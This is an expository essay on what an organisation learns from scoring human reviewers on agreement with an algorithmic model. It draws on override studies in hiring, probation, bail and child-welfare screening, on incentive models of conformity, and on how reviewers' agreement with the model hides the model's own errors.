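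The reasoning is sound, and it also applies in medicine. Alkhattab and Bokhary say that an expert's reading of an X-ray is an adequate standard for a system if its makers claim only that it finds what is visible on the X-ray. The problem arises when the makers describe agreement with that reading as detecting disease. Similarly, an office could honestly report its agreement rate as compliance with the rule, provided nobody later presents the figure as the accuracy of its decisions.

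But the objection holds only if the software applies the rule correctly to correct facts. If someone has typed a monthly income into the box for weekly income, the output is wrong under the rule, and a caseworker who notices will lose a mark for fixing it. Catching such errors is also the main reason to keep a person in a job that software could otherwise do alone, so the premise that the objection was meant to refute applies again.

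The rule also has to be the one that governs the decision. A Medicare Advantage plan must decide whether a patient meets Medicare's coverage criteria, and a projected length of stay, which is a prediction about patients like her, does not determine whether she does. Pretrial risk assessments come closer to being such a rule, because agencies adopt them partly so that officers will treat similar defendants alike. But the National Institute of Corrections expects officers to override the tool occasionally. An agency that follows this advice does not regard the tool's output as correct by definition, so it has no grounds for treating its recommendation rate as a measure of accuracy.

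## When departing from the model is a sign of poor judgement

An organisation can admit that its model makes mistakes and still have a good reason to discourage overrides. The argument goes:

1. The model is right more often than its reviewers would be if they decided alone.
2. The reviewers cannot tell which of the model's outputs are wrong.
3. So an override is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

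A manager can treat a low agreement rate as a warning sign without believing that the model is always right. He only has to believe that a reviewer who changes many of the model's recommendations probably makes more of them worse than better.

Both premises are necessary. A reviewer who always enters her own answer is exactly as accurate as she would be alone, so if the model is better than she is, the office would do better without her. But most reviewers follow the model in most cases and depart from it only when something looks wrong. Such a reviewer could be much less accurate than the model when working alone and still improve on it if she could choose the right cases, so the argument also needs the second premise, that she can't.

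### The condition under which overrides help

A reviewer's repairs make up (1 − *m*)·*b* of all cases, and her mistakes make up *m*·(1 − *a*). Her overrides help on balance when the repairs outnumber the mistakes:

*(1 − m)·b > m·(1 − a)*

This holds however many possible answers a case has, because *b* counts only the errors that she replaces with the right answer. Dividing both sides gives a version that is easier to interpret:

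*b ÷ (1 − a) > m ÷ (1 − m)*

The left side is how many times more likely she is to correct a wrong output than to change a right one. The right side is the odds that the model is right. If the model is right 90% of the time, the left side has to be more than 9. At 95% it has to be more than 19, and at 99% more than 99. If she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, the left side is at most 1, and her overrides do harm whenever the model is right more than half the time.

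The hypothetical caseworker accepts 95% of the model's correct recommendations and catches 60% of its errors, so she is 12 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. Suppose she reviews 2,000 files with her usual model, which is right on 90% of them. She corrects 120 of its 200 errors and wrongly changes 90 of its 1,800 correct answers, so the office makes 30 more correct decisions than it would by always following the model.

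Suppose the office buys a model that is right on 95% of files, and her two rates stay the same. Over another 2,000 files, she corrects 60 of the model's 100 errors and spoils 95 of its 1,900 correct answers. The office ends up with 35 more wrong decisions than if it had accepted every recommendation. At these rates, her changes do more harm than good once the model's accuracy passes about 92.3%.

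Her agreement rate rises from 89.5% to 92.25%. A manager who watched only that figure would think her work had improved just as it began to do damage. Assuming that her rates stay the same is probably generous to her, since a better model may leave only the errors that are hard to spot.

### Whether models are more accurate than people

Psychologists have compared people with formulas for more than 70 years. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinical prediction, in which an expert thinks over the facts of a case and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

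In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies of many kinds of prediction and concluded that formulas were almost always equal or superior to human judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that in studies of human health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

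In more than half of the studies, the formula had no large lead. That still favours the formula in practice, because it costs less than an expert and is more consistent. But the result is weaker than people sometimes take it to be, and an organisation can't assume that its model is much better than its staff.

These studies mostly compared a person working alone with a formula used alone. They support the first premise but provide little evidence for the second, since an expert who is less accurate than the formula overall might still know when to ignore it. In Meehl's standard example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he won't. Dawes, Faust and Meehl answered in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to make such exceptions make too many, and that most of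 them are mistaken.

### Whether reviewers can tell when the model is wrong

Testing that answer requires records of real overrides and their outcomes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, obtained such records from 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the questionnaire, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

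The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They judged the hires mainly by how long each one stayed, which matters to these firms because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training. The test predicted length of stay. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

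Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the test scores of the available applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. At the firms that recorded output per hour, which employed about a quarter of the workers, exceptions were not associated with higher output.

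The study was observational, and its main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see which applicants were offered jobs. A manager whose green applicants all turned down his offers would look as if he had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit this problem but could not remove it.

Probation officers provide a larger sample. In the American federal system, an officer scores each person under supervision on 15 risk factors, and the total places that person in one of four risk levels. The officer may then change the level with a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had overridden the level for 10.6% of them, and almost always raised it.

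The researchers compared the original levels with the changed ones using AUC, the chance that a scale ranks a random person the police later rearrested above a random person they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among the people whose levels officers changed, the original levels had an AUC of 0.67 and the new ones 0.56.

Most of that drop is weak evidence about officers' judgement. About half of the overrides followed written policy on particular groups, chiefly people convicted of sex offences. Officers moved 93% of that group into the highest level, so the levels could hardly rank the people in it. The policy may also have been meant to reflect how serious a new crime would be, whereas the study counted any arrest, even for a minor offence. For discretionary overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

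That is a small decline, but the arrest figures show where it came from. Officers used their discretion to move about 5,100 people from low risk to the next level up. Police later rearrested 7.6% of the people moved up this way, which is close to the 7.4% rate for people the tool had originally rated low and far below the 20.6% rate for people it had originally placed at the higher level. The most common reason officers gave for moving people up was substance abuse. The tool already covers some of their most frequent reasons, so they may have counted the same facts twice.

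Closer supervision is another possible explanation. People at higher levels get more of it, and if supervision prevents crime, a correct decision to raise someone's level would look like a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the original and the changed levels. That doesn't rule it out, because both rates cover the same people and would match whether or not supervision worked. The earlier studies they reviewed, from Canada and Ohio, mostly also found that predictions were worse after overrides, although the decline in Ohio was not statistically significant. Supervision could have affected those results too.

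The 10.6% override rate also falls within the 5 to 15% that the National Institute of Corrections suggests for pretrial officers, who do a related but different job. The overrides were not good ones, even though their number was moderate.

### The bail judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) has the most careful design of these studies and the result most relevant to agreement scores. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a points scale recommends release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

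The law there tells judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means missed court dates and new arrests. The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. A judge therefore does worse than the algorithm only if she picks the wrong people to release, not merely because she is more lenient. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated the algorithm's results by relying on the fact that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random.

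The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The algorithm was only a points scale. When the researchers replaced it with a stronger machine-learning model trained on the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%.

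The other 10% of judges beat the points scale. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way as their colleagues did, but they seem to have differed in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

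Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did. Judges who improved on the algorithm would have received much the same agreement scores as judges who made things worse.

In hiring, by contrast, managers who overrode the model more often got worse results, so a count of overrides would have roughly identified the managers with poorer judgement. Whether such a count identifies poor reviewers depends on the workplace, and the only way to find out is to look at outcomes there.

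Raising agreement does not reliably improve results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and afterwards they returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed, so agreement can rise sharply without much benefit. However, the judges had a political reason to detain more people, so the study does not show what a well-designed incentive would do.

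### Screeners who saw the wrong score

The evidence against the second premise comes from a software fault at a child maltreatment hotline, where workers decide which reports deserve investigation. A tool showed the workers a risk score for each call, but some scores were wrong because the system had miscalculated its inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether the workers noticed the wrong scores.

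The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was a wrong estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the agency introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes part of their success to being able to look up a family's correct history with child welfare services when the system had miscalculated it.

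The finding that workers follow wrong scores less often than right ones refutes the claim that reviewers can't tell wrong scores from right ones at all. But it doesn't show that overrides help on balance. If a model is 90% accurate, overrides help only when a worker is more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer.

The studies may seem to disagree because they involve different kinds of error. When a score has been miscalculated, the worker can find evidence of the mistake in records she can open. In the bail study, the algorithm usually had the correct facts and applied its scale properly, and its errors were predictions that didn't come true. To spot such an error in advance, a judge needs relevant information that the algorithm lacks and must give it the right weight. Most of the judges couldn't do both. Radiologists may face a similar problem. Angelova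 and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

A reviewer may therefore be good at noticing broken inputs but bad at second-guessing sound predictions. An organisation that discourages all overrides to stop the second-guessing will also discourage staff from reporting broken inputs. The tools in the hiring, bail and probation studies all reduced a fixed list of facts to a simple rating. A large language model can make other kinds of error, such as inventing a document, and some of these are easier to check than a forecast. Studies of simple rating tools do not establish how well people catch such errors.

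### What the studies used as the right answer

The evidence for discouraging overrides is fairly strong, but none of it comes from measuring agreement alone. Each group of researchers had some other way to find out whether people had departed from the model for good reason:

| Study | Who could override | What the researchers checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hiring managers | How long workers stayed | More exceptions, shorter stays |
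| Cohen and colleagues | Probation officers | Arrests within two years | Changed risk levels predicted less well |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | Missed court dates and new arrests | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare screeners | Whether the displayed score was miscalculated | Screeners followed wrong scores less often |

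If the model's output had been the reference standard, the bail study could not have found its 10%, and the hotline workers would have appeared to perform worst when they correctly rejected a faulty score.

The findings do justify steps to limit bad overrides. An organisation might ask for evidence before it allows a departure, or let only people with a good record depart from certain kinds of recommendation. The findings can also justify a limited use of the agreement rate. Suppose an office checks a few years of outcomes and finds, as the hiring study did, that staff who override most often do worst. It could then use override counts as a simple way to identify staff whose work needs a closer look, without treating a high count as proof of poor judgement. It could repeat the study whenever the model or the work changes.

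Anyone who firmly believes both premises should want to replace reviewers with the model, not just score them on agreement with it. If no reviewer can improve on the model, the best agreement rate is 100%, and the office could get the same decisions without paying a reviewer. The usual reply is that many settings, including bail, require a person to make the final decision, so encouraging that person to follow the model is the closest available option to automation. That position is coherent, but an organisation that takes it should not also tell the public that a person checks the model's work.

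### Consistency between reviewers

Another reason to discourage departures from the model is consistency, which matters whether or not the model is more accurate than the reviewers. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that organisations pay too little attention to unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. If two families in identical circumstances apply for housing support, and only one gets it because its file went to a more generous caseworker, the other family has a fair complaint even if nobody knows which decision was right.

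Variation among reviewers also adds to error. When the answer is a number, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose several reviewers estimate how many days the same patient needs in a nursing home. They are right on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of six days, so the average squared error is 36. If they all adopt a model's projection that is four days too short, they all make the same error, but the average squared error falls to 16.

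If the model is seven days too short, the figure rises to 49. The reviewers are just as consistent with one another in either case, so we can't tell from consistency alone whether the change was worth making. When reviewers vary around the right answer, some patients like this one get too many days and others too few, but if every reviewer follows a model that is too short, all of these patients get too few.

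Agreement with a model is also an indirect way to measure consistency. Two reviewers who each match the model on 90% of yes-or-no cases will agree with each other every time if they override the same cases, but only 80% of the time if they override entirely different ones. To measure consistency directly, an office needs to use inter-rater reliability.

Judging whether a reviewer is consistent requires deciding which cases are alike. A bail algorithm may give two defendants the same score although one needs treatment for an addiction and the other does not. If the tool recommends the same conditions for both, a judge who sets different conditions lowers her agreement rate, even though she has not treated like cases differently.

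An organisation that wants uniform decisions can still reasonably track how often its staff follow the model, as long as it labels the figure accurately, for example as "adherence to the model" or "consistency with the model". "Consistency between reviewers" should refer only to a comparison of reviewers with one another. None of these figures may be called accuracy or decision quality. A report that uses them should list overrides as departures, because the figures don't show which overrides were errors.

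## How reviewers respond to being scored on agreement

A reviewer who knows that her manager counts her overrides has a reason to accept the model's recommendation even when she thinks it is wrong. The strength of that reason depends on what else earns her credit and on how often anyone finds out whether she was right.

### The override threshold

Suppose a reviewer earns α points whenever her yes-or-no decision matches the model's recommendation. Whichever way she decides, someone independently checks the case with probability *q*, and the check always finds the right answer. If the case is checked and her decision was correct, she earns another β points. (The rewards α and β are unrelated to the rates *a* and *b*.) After reading the file and seeing the recommendation, she thinks the probability that the model is wrong is *p*.

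On average, accepting the recommendation earns her *α + qβ(1 − p)* points and overriding it earns her *qβp*. If she cares only about points, she overrides when

*qβp > α + qβ(1 − p)*

which rearranges to

*p > 1/2 + α ÷ (2qβ)*

With no reward for agreement, α is zero and she overrides whenever she thinks the model is more likely wrong than right. The office should want the same thing if both kinds of error cost it the same. Any reward for agreement raises the threshold, and rare checks raise it further. If she earns one point for agreeing and five for a correct decision that somebody checks, the thresholds are:

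| Share of cases checked (*q*) | She overrides if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 25% | 0.9 |
| 10% | Never |

At 10% the formula gives a threshold of 1.5, which no probability can exceed, so she accepts even a recommendation that she knows is wrong. This happens whenever α is at least *qβ*, because the guaranteed credit for agreeing is then worth at least as much as the chance of credit for being right. Unreliable checks also raise the threshold. If the auditor is right only 80% of the time, the threshold at *q* = 0.5 rises from 0.7 to about 0.83, because he will sometimes mark a correct override as a mistake.

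A hypothetical reviewer handles 200 files in a month, and the model is right on 180 of them. She suspects an error in 20 files, putting the probability at 90% for ten of them and 60% for the other ten. Her estimates are accurate, so the model is wrong on nine of the first ten and six of the second ten. She misses the model's other five errors.

| Rewards | Overrides | *A* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
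| Nothing for agreement | 20 | 90% | 95% |
| α = 1, β = 5, *q* = 0.5 | 10 | 95% | 94% |
| α = 1, β = 5, *q* = 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

Her manager sees agreement climb to 100% while her accuracy falls to the level of the model.

The first step lowers accuracy only slightly, because the reviewer gives up the overrides she was least sure of. It could even raise her accuracy if she were overconfident. For example, if the recommendations she thought 60% likely to be wrong were wrong only 40% of the time, dropping those ten overrides would raise her accuracy by a percentage point. Many of the hiring managers and bail judges who did worse than their algorithms may have been overconfident, so a small reward for agreement might have improved their decisions, though a large one would also have stopped the good overrides.

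The reward also affects whether she reads the files. If the office checks half the cases and gives no points for agreement, reading the 200 files earns her 25 points more than accepting everything unread. If it gives a point for each agreement, reading earns her only ten points more. If it then checks only a tenth of the cases, reading earns her nothing extra, because she never overrides the model.

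Some employers set a target, as naviHealth reportedly did, and a target creates a different incentive from a reward for each case. If the manager demands 95% agreement over 200 files, the reviewer can override the model ten times without penalty but may lose her job over an eleventh. She will probably save her overrides for the cases she is surest about. That works tolerably well until the model makes more mistakes than usual, when she needs more than ten overrides but is still allowed only ten.

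### Prendergast's yes men

Economists have studied this problem with a manager's opinion in place of a model's. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when firms rely on subjective evaluations of performance.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a manager who wants to estimate some number and an employee who can work to form a good estimate of it. The manager has a rougher estimate of his own, and nobody will ever learn the true number, so he can only reward her effort by paying her according to how close her estimate comes to his. This encourages her to work, because a careful estimate will usually land nearer to his than a careless one. But she can also get closer by finding out what he thinks, and he gains nothing from that.

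Suppose a reviewer estimates how many days a patient needs in a nursing home, and her pay falls with the square of the distance between her estimate and another person's. She does best by reporting what she expects him to say. If she has no separate information about his opinion, and his errors average out to zero, that report is the same as her honest estimate. If her own estimate is 20 days but she has heard him say that such patients need 14, her best report moves towards 14.

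Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honest reports, so the trade-off comes from how the firm pays people. Competition can make the problem worse. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, show that employees who compete for rank may make investment decisions that agree too closely with preconceived notions. A manager who ranks reviewers on a leaderboard by their agreement with the model should expect them to agree with it too often.

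Overcoming Bias objects that most real bosses of yes men make their opinions clear, so the theory doesn't fit them. In the model, a boss who revealed his estimate before the employee started work could not encourage any effort, because the employee could just repeat the estimate.

When the model's recommendation is on the reviewer's screen, she can match it without reading the file. An agreement score then keeps the pressure to conform but loses the encouragement to work that was the reason for basing pay on agreement. An office could restore some of that encouragement by scoring only decisions made without seeing the recommendation. The reviewer would then have to read the file to have a good chance of matching the model, although she would still do best by predicting its output, including any mistakes she had learned to expect.

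### Output agreement

Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem with no manager. An organisation that pays non-experts to do small tasks, such as labelling pictures, often cannot check their answers. A popular method, output agreement, gives two people the same task and scores them on how closely their answers match.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that these mechanisms elicit participants' common knowledge, which may leave out some of what each of them knows. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. For example, two strangers might label a photograph of a small brown bird that one of them recognises as a dunnock. She expects the other to write "bird", so she writes "bird" too. Her answer is true, but the organisation collecting the labels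 doesn't learn the species.

*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013), an earlier draft, defends the method as useful because it elicits the correct answer according to the participants' common knowledge. That may be enough for labelling ordinary photographs, but it is a poor fit for a reviewer who is valuable partly because she knows things the model doesn't, such as what an applicant has told her by telephone.

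The comparison has limits. In output agreement, two people answer without seeing each other's answers, and each has a reason to anticipate what the other will say. The model doesn't adjust its output to suit the reviewer, and she usually sees that output before she decides, so she doesn't have to work out what she and the model have in common.

### Recommendations that make deviation costly

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who gets advice from an algorithm and has a personal stake in following it. For example, a judge must decide whether to release or detain a defendant. She and the algorithm each have some information that the other lacks. If she releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, and he then commits a crime, she suffers an extra loss beyond the ordinary loss from the mistake.

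If wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining someone each carry a loss of 1, a judge releases defendants whose chance of misconduct is at most a half. If wrongly releasing someone the algorithm recommended detaining carries an extra loss of 2, the limit for those defendants falls to a quarter. She then detains some of them even though her own information, combined with the algorithm's, favours release.

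One can add this extra loss to a simple example in the paper. The judge and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the numbers sum to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above 0.5. A judge with no extra loss makes the wrong decision in 12.5% of the cases where the algorithm recommends detention. The extra loss raises that to about 15.6%, and a judge who followed every such recommendation would be wrong in 25% of them.

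McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none when the extra loss is very large and the algorithm's information is much less useful than the judge's. They suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is uncertain, which leaves the judge free to use what she knows. They allow that pressure to follow the algorithm may help in one case, when the judge weighs the two kinds of error differently from the algorithm's designers.

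In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, the extra loss arises only if the override turns out to be wrong, so a judge who is certain of being right still overrides. An agreement score deducts a point for every override, including correct ones. This scoring matches an extension of their model, in which any deviation carries a fixed penalty and people may follow advice they know is wrong. If each kind of error carries a loss of *qβ* and any deviation carries a penalty of α, that extension gives the same override threshold as before. McLaughlin and Spiess consider the fixed penalty less realistic for most of the situations they have in mind, but note that it suits cases where the designer imposes a penalty whatever the outcome.

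Their model assumes that the judge interprets the recommendation correctly and knows how reliable it is. Real reviewers may know neither.

### Experiments on accountability

All three theories predict that people will conform when they are rewarded for it. Experiments have instead mostly tested whether making people answer for the quality of their work stops them from following a faulty machine.

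In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. People with this bias miss problems that the aid hasn't flagged and follow its instructions even when other evidence contradicts them. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can raise performance, but adds that surprisingly little research exists on how accountability works when people share a task with machines.

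*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports earlier studies that also tested accountability as a remedy, with two groups of participants. The results with professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of highly automated aircraft to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and the reason may simply be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

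These experiments are relevant to β and *q* in the threshold formula because they gave participants a stronger reason to be right. No one earned a reward for agreeing with the machine, so α stayed at zero. The results suggest that holding people accountable for accuracy can reduce blind acceptance, at least in some groups, but we can't estimate from them how much an agreement score would increase it.

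More recent research on AI advice has mostly varied the advice and how it is presented. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments on explanations, on statements of uncertainty, and on whether people see the advice before or after making a provisional judgement. Of the work they cite, a 2023 study by Albright comes closest to the present question. It isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risks. This suggests that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge expects from a decision, as well as the judge's beliefs about the defendant. But the study examined the effect of recommendations, not the effect of scoring judges on whether they follow them.

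### Three reasons for the same decision

Suppose three reviewers each match the model on 97% of their files. One reaches her own conclusion, which is usually the same as the model's. Another is often unsure and trusts the model. The third thinks the model is wrong in a fair number of cases but doesn't want to lose points. Their records look identical, but they would respond differently if the office hid the recommendation or dropped the score:

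| Reason for matching | Thinks the recommendation is right? | If the office hides the recommendation | If the office drops the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | Yes, from her own reading | Same decision | Same decision |
| Deference to advice | Yes, because the model recommended it | Decision may change | Same decision |
| Avoiding a penalty | Often no | Decision may change | Decision may change |

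Blind review can therefore identify honest agreement, but it can't distinguish deference from fear of a penalty. To do that, an office has to leave some randomly chosen cases unscored, or ask reviewers for a private opinion that doesn't count towards their score.

Deference can be sensible. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that people may follow an instruction against their own evidence because the instruction carries information. Suppose the file alone makes the caseworker 60% confident that an applicant doesn't qualify, but a model that is right 90% of the time recommends payment. If the model's errors are independent of hers and equally common in both directions, she should now be only about 14% confident that the applicant doesn't qualify. Accepting the recommendation is the right decision whether or not she is scored on agreement.

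By the same calculation, scoring a reviewer makes her defer more to the model. Without a score, she should override this model only if her own evidence makes her more than 90% confident. With a score, if α = 1, β = 5 and half the cases are checked, that threshold rises to about 95%. A manager cannot tell from her agreement rate how many of her acceptances were cases where her own evidence put her confidence between those two figures.

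People also defer to wrong advice when their agreement isn't scored. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes students who followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions from an automated aid, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate. If an office introduces a model and an agreement score on the same day, it would be a mistake to blame the score for all the errors that reviewers then accept. Kim and Ryu suggest that some people may instead defy an instruction to appear capable, so some overrides may also reflect a concern for reputation.

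### Duty and blame

The threshold formula treats the reviewer as someone who cares only about points. Many reviewers are nurses, doctors or lawyers with professional duties, and most people would feel bad about knowingly refusing support to a family that qualified. Let *d* be the cost to her of accepting a wrong recommendation, whether from her conscience or from fear of a complaint. She then overrides when

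*p > (α + qβ) ÷ (2qβ + d)*

With α = 1, β = 5 and a tenth of the cases checked, a reviewer who cares only about points never overrides the model. A reviewer whose *d* is 1, equal to what she earns for agreeing, overrides whenever *p* is above 0.75. So a modest sense of duty can restore many of the overrides that the score would suppress, especially those she is surest about.

Fear of blame can also make the reviewer in the example more likely to agree with the model. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a bad outcome draws more scrutiny when the decision-maker went against a recommendation. A hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the test favoured the applicant, and a doctor can defend a bad outcome more easily after following the standard. If the reviewer fears a wrong override as much as a wrong acceptance, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.83.

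Whether fear of blame makes a reviewer more or less likely to follow advice depends on which mistakes come to light. When a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out, but a crime by someone she released may reach the newspapers. Fear of blame would therefore make her more likely to accept advice to detain and less likely to accept advice to release. That may be why elected bail judges followed more recommendations to detain just before an election.

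Reviewers' sense of duty may also weaken over time. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems may reduce a user's sense of moral agency and responsibility, which could erode accountability. A reviewer who comes to see the model as the decision-maker will be less reluctant to accept its errors.

There is very little field evidence on the effect of the score itself, so we largely don't know how these forces balance in a real workplace. The pressure insiders reported at naviHealth came with a change of owner, and the Justice Department says RealPage's users also had to justify their overrides in writing, so neither case shows the effect of the score alone. Tennis umpires changed their calls once electronic review could expose their mistakes, but that review measures where the ball landed, so it checks their accuracy, not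 their agreement with a model.

An employer could test how scoring affects reviewers by telling a random half of them that their agreement rate will count in their evaluations. Both halves would need the same recommendations and the same chance of an independent check. The employer could then measure the harm from scoring by how many fewer of the model's errors the scored half caught, and the benefit by how many fewer of its correct answers they wrongly changed.

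## How the model's errors drop out of the record

An office may learn about its model's mistakes only from the cases where a reviewer changed the recommendation, because nobody has a reason to reopen a file when the reviewer and the model agree. If both make the same mistake, the office counts the case as a success for both.

Suppose an office runs 10,000 cases through a model that is right on 9,000 of them. The office's reviewers accept 98% of the correct recommendations and catch 30% of the wrong ones. They override the model 480 times, correcting 300 errors and replacing 180 right answers with wrong ones. An investigator who never makes mistakes then re-examines only those 480 cases. She finds 300 model errors, and the office reports an error rate of 3%. She misses the other 700 errors because they are among the 9,520 cases where the reviewers agreed with the model.

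The office then starts scoring its reviewers on agreement with the model. The model stays the same, but the reviewers respond by accepting every correct recommendation and catching only 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Before scoring | After scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| Disagreements | 480 | 50 |
| Overrides that prove right | 62.5% | 100% |
| Model errors the investigator finds | 300 (3%) | 50 (0.5%) |
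| Model errors among the agreements | 700 | 950 |
| True model error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 880 | 950 |

The office can see only the first four rows, and they all seem to show progress. The reviewers agree with the model more often, their overrides are always right, and the model appears to make a sixth as many errors, but 70 more people get the wrong decision.

Even with a perfect investigator, the visible error rate is only the part of the true rate that reviewers catch:

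*visible error rate = (1 − m)·b*

The model's recorded error rate falls if the model improves or if reviewers become less watchful. It would drop from 3% to 0.5% if reviewers went on catching 30% of errors while the model's true error rate fell from 10% to about 1.7%. The same drop would appear if the true error rate stayed at 10% while the share of errors reviewers caught fell from 30% to 5%.

The investigator can't work out the catch rate from these files either, because they reveal only the model errors that reviewers caught, so the reviewers would appear to have missed none. Before scoring began, the 480 disagreements alone showed only that the model's error rate was between 3%, if all the agreements were right, and 98.2%, if all were wrong.

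The disagreements show exactly how much the reviewers add to the model's accuracy. The reviewers added 1.2 percentage points before scoring, when they made 300 repairs and 180 mistakes, and 0.5 points afterwards. To find out how often the model is wrong, a manager also has to examine some of the agreements.

The errors that reviewers catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors come from faulty inputs and 800 from forecasts that turn out wrong. If reviewers catch 160 of the faulty inputs but only 140 of the bad forecasts, faulty inputs make up more than half of the errors on record but only a fifth of all errors. The office might then spend its budget on better data entry even though most of the errors come from the forecasts.

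### Discrepant analysis and verification bias

Medical researchers have named two versions of this fault. One, verification bias, arises when a patient's test result affects whether doctors confirm whether she has the disease. Suppose a scan picks up 60 of 100 cancers, and doctors take a biopsy only when the scan is positive. Every cancer they confirm is one the scan found, so the scan appears to miss none. The office's reviewers appear to catch every model error for the same reason.

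In discrepant analysis, researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only on the patients for whom the first two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically don't recommend this method, because it produces biased estimates. Every disagreement initially counts as an error by the new test. The third test can clear some of these errors but can't add any, because researchers don't retest the patients on whom the first two tests agreed.

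*Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* compared a new test for the germs behind certain brain infections with an established one and examined 21 discrepancies. In ten, the new test had apparently detected a germ that wasn't there, and in eleven it had apparently missed one. Seven samples had too little fluid left for more testing, so the researchers relied on the original hospital results for those. The evidence supported the new test in nine of the 21 cases, and each of those nine changes raised its score. The researchers may have been right about all nine, but their procedure could not have revealed an infection that both tests missed.

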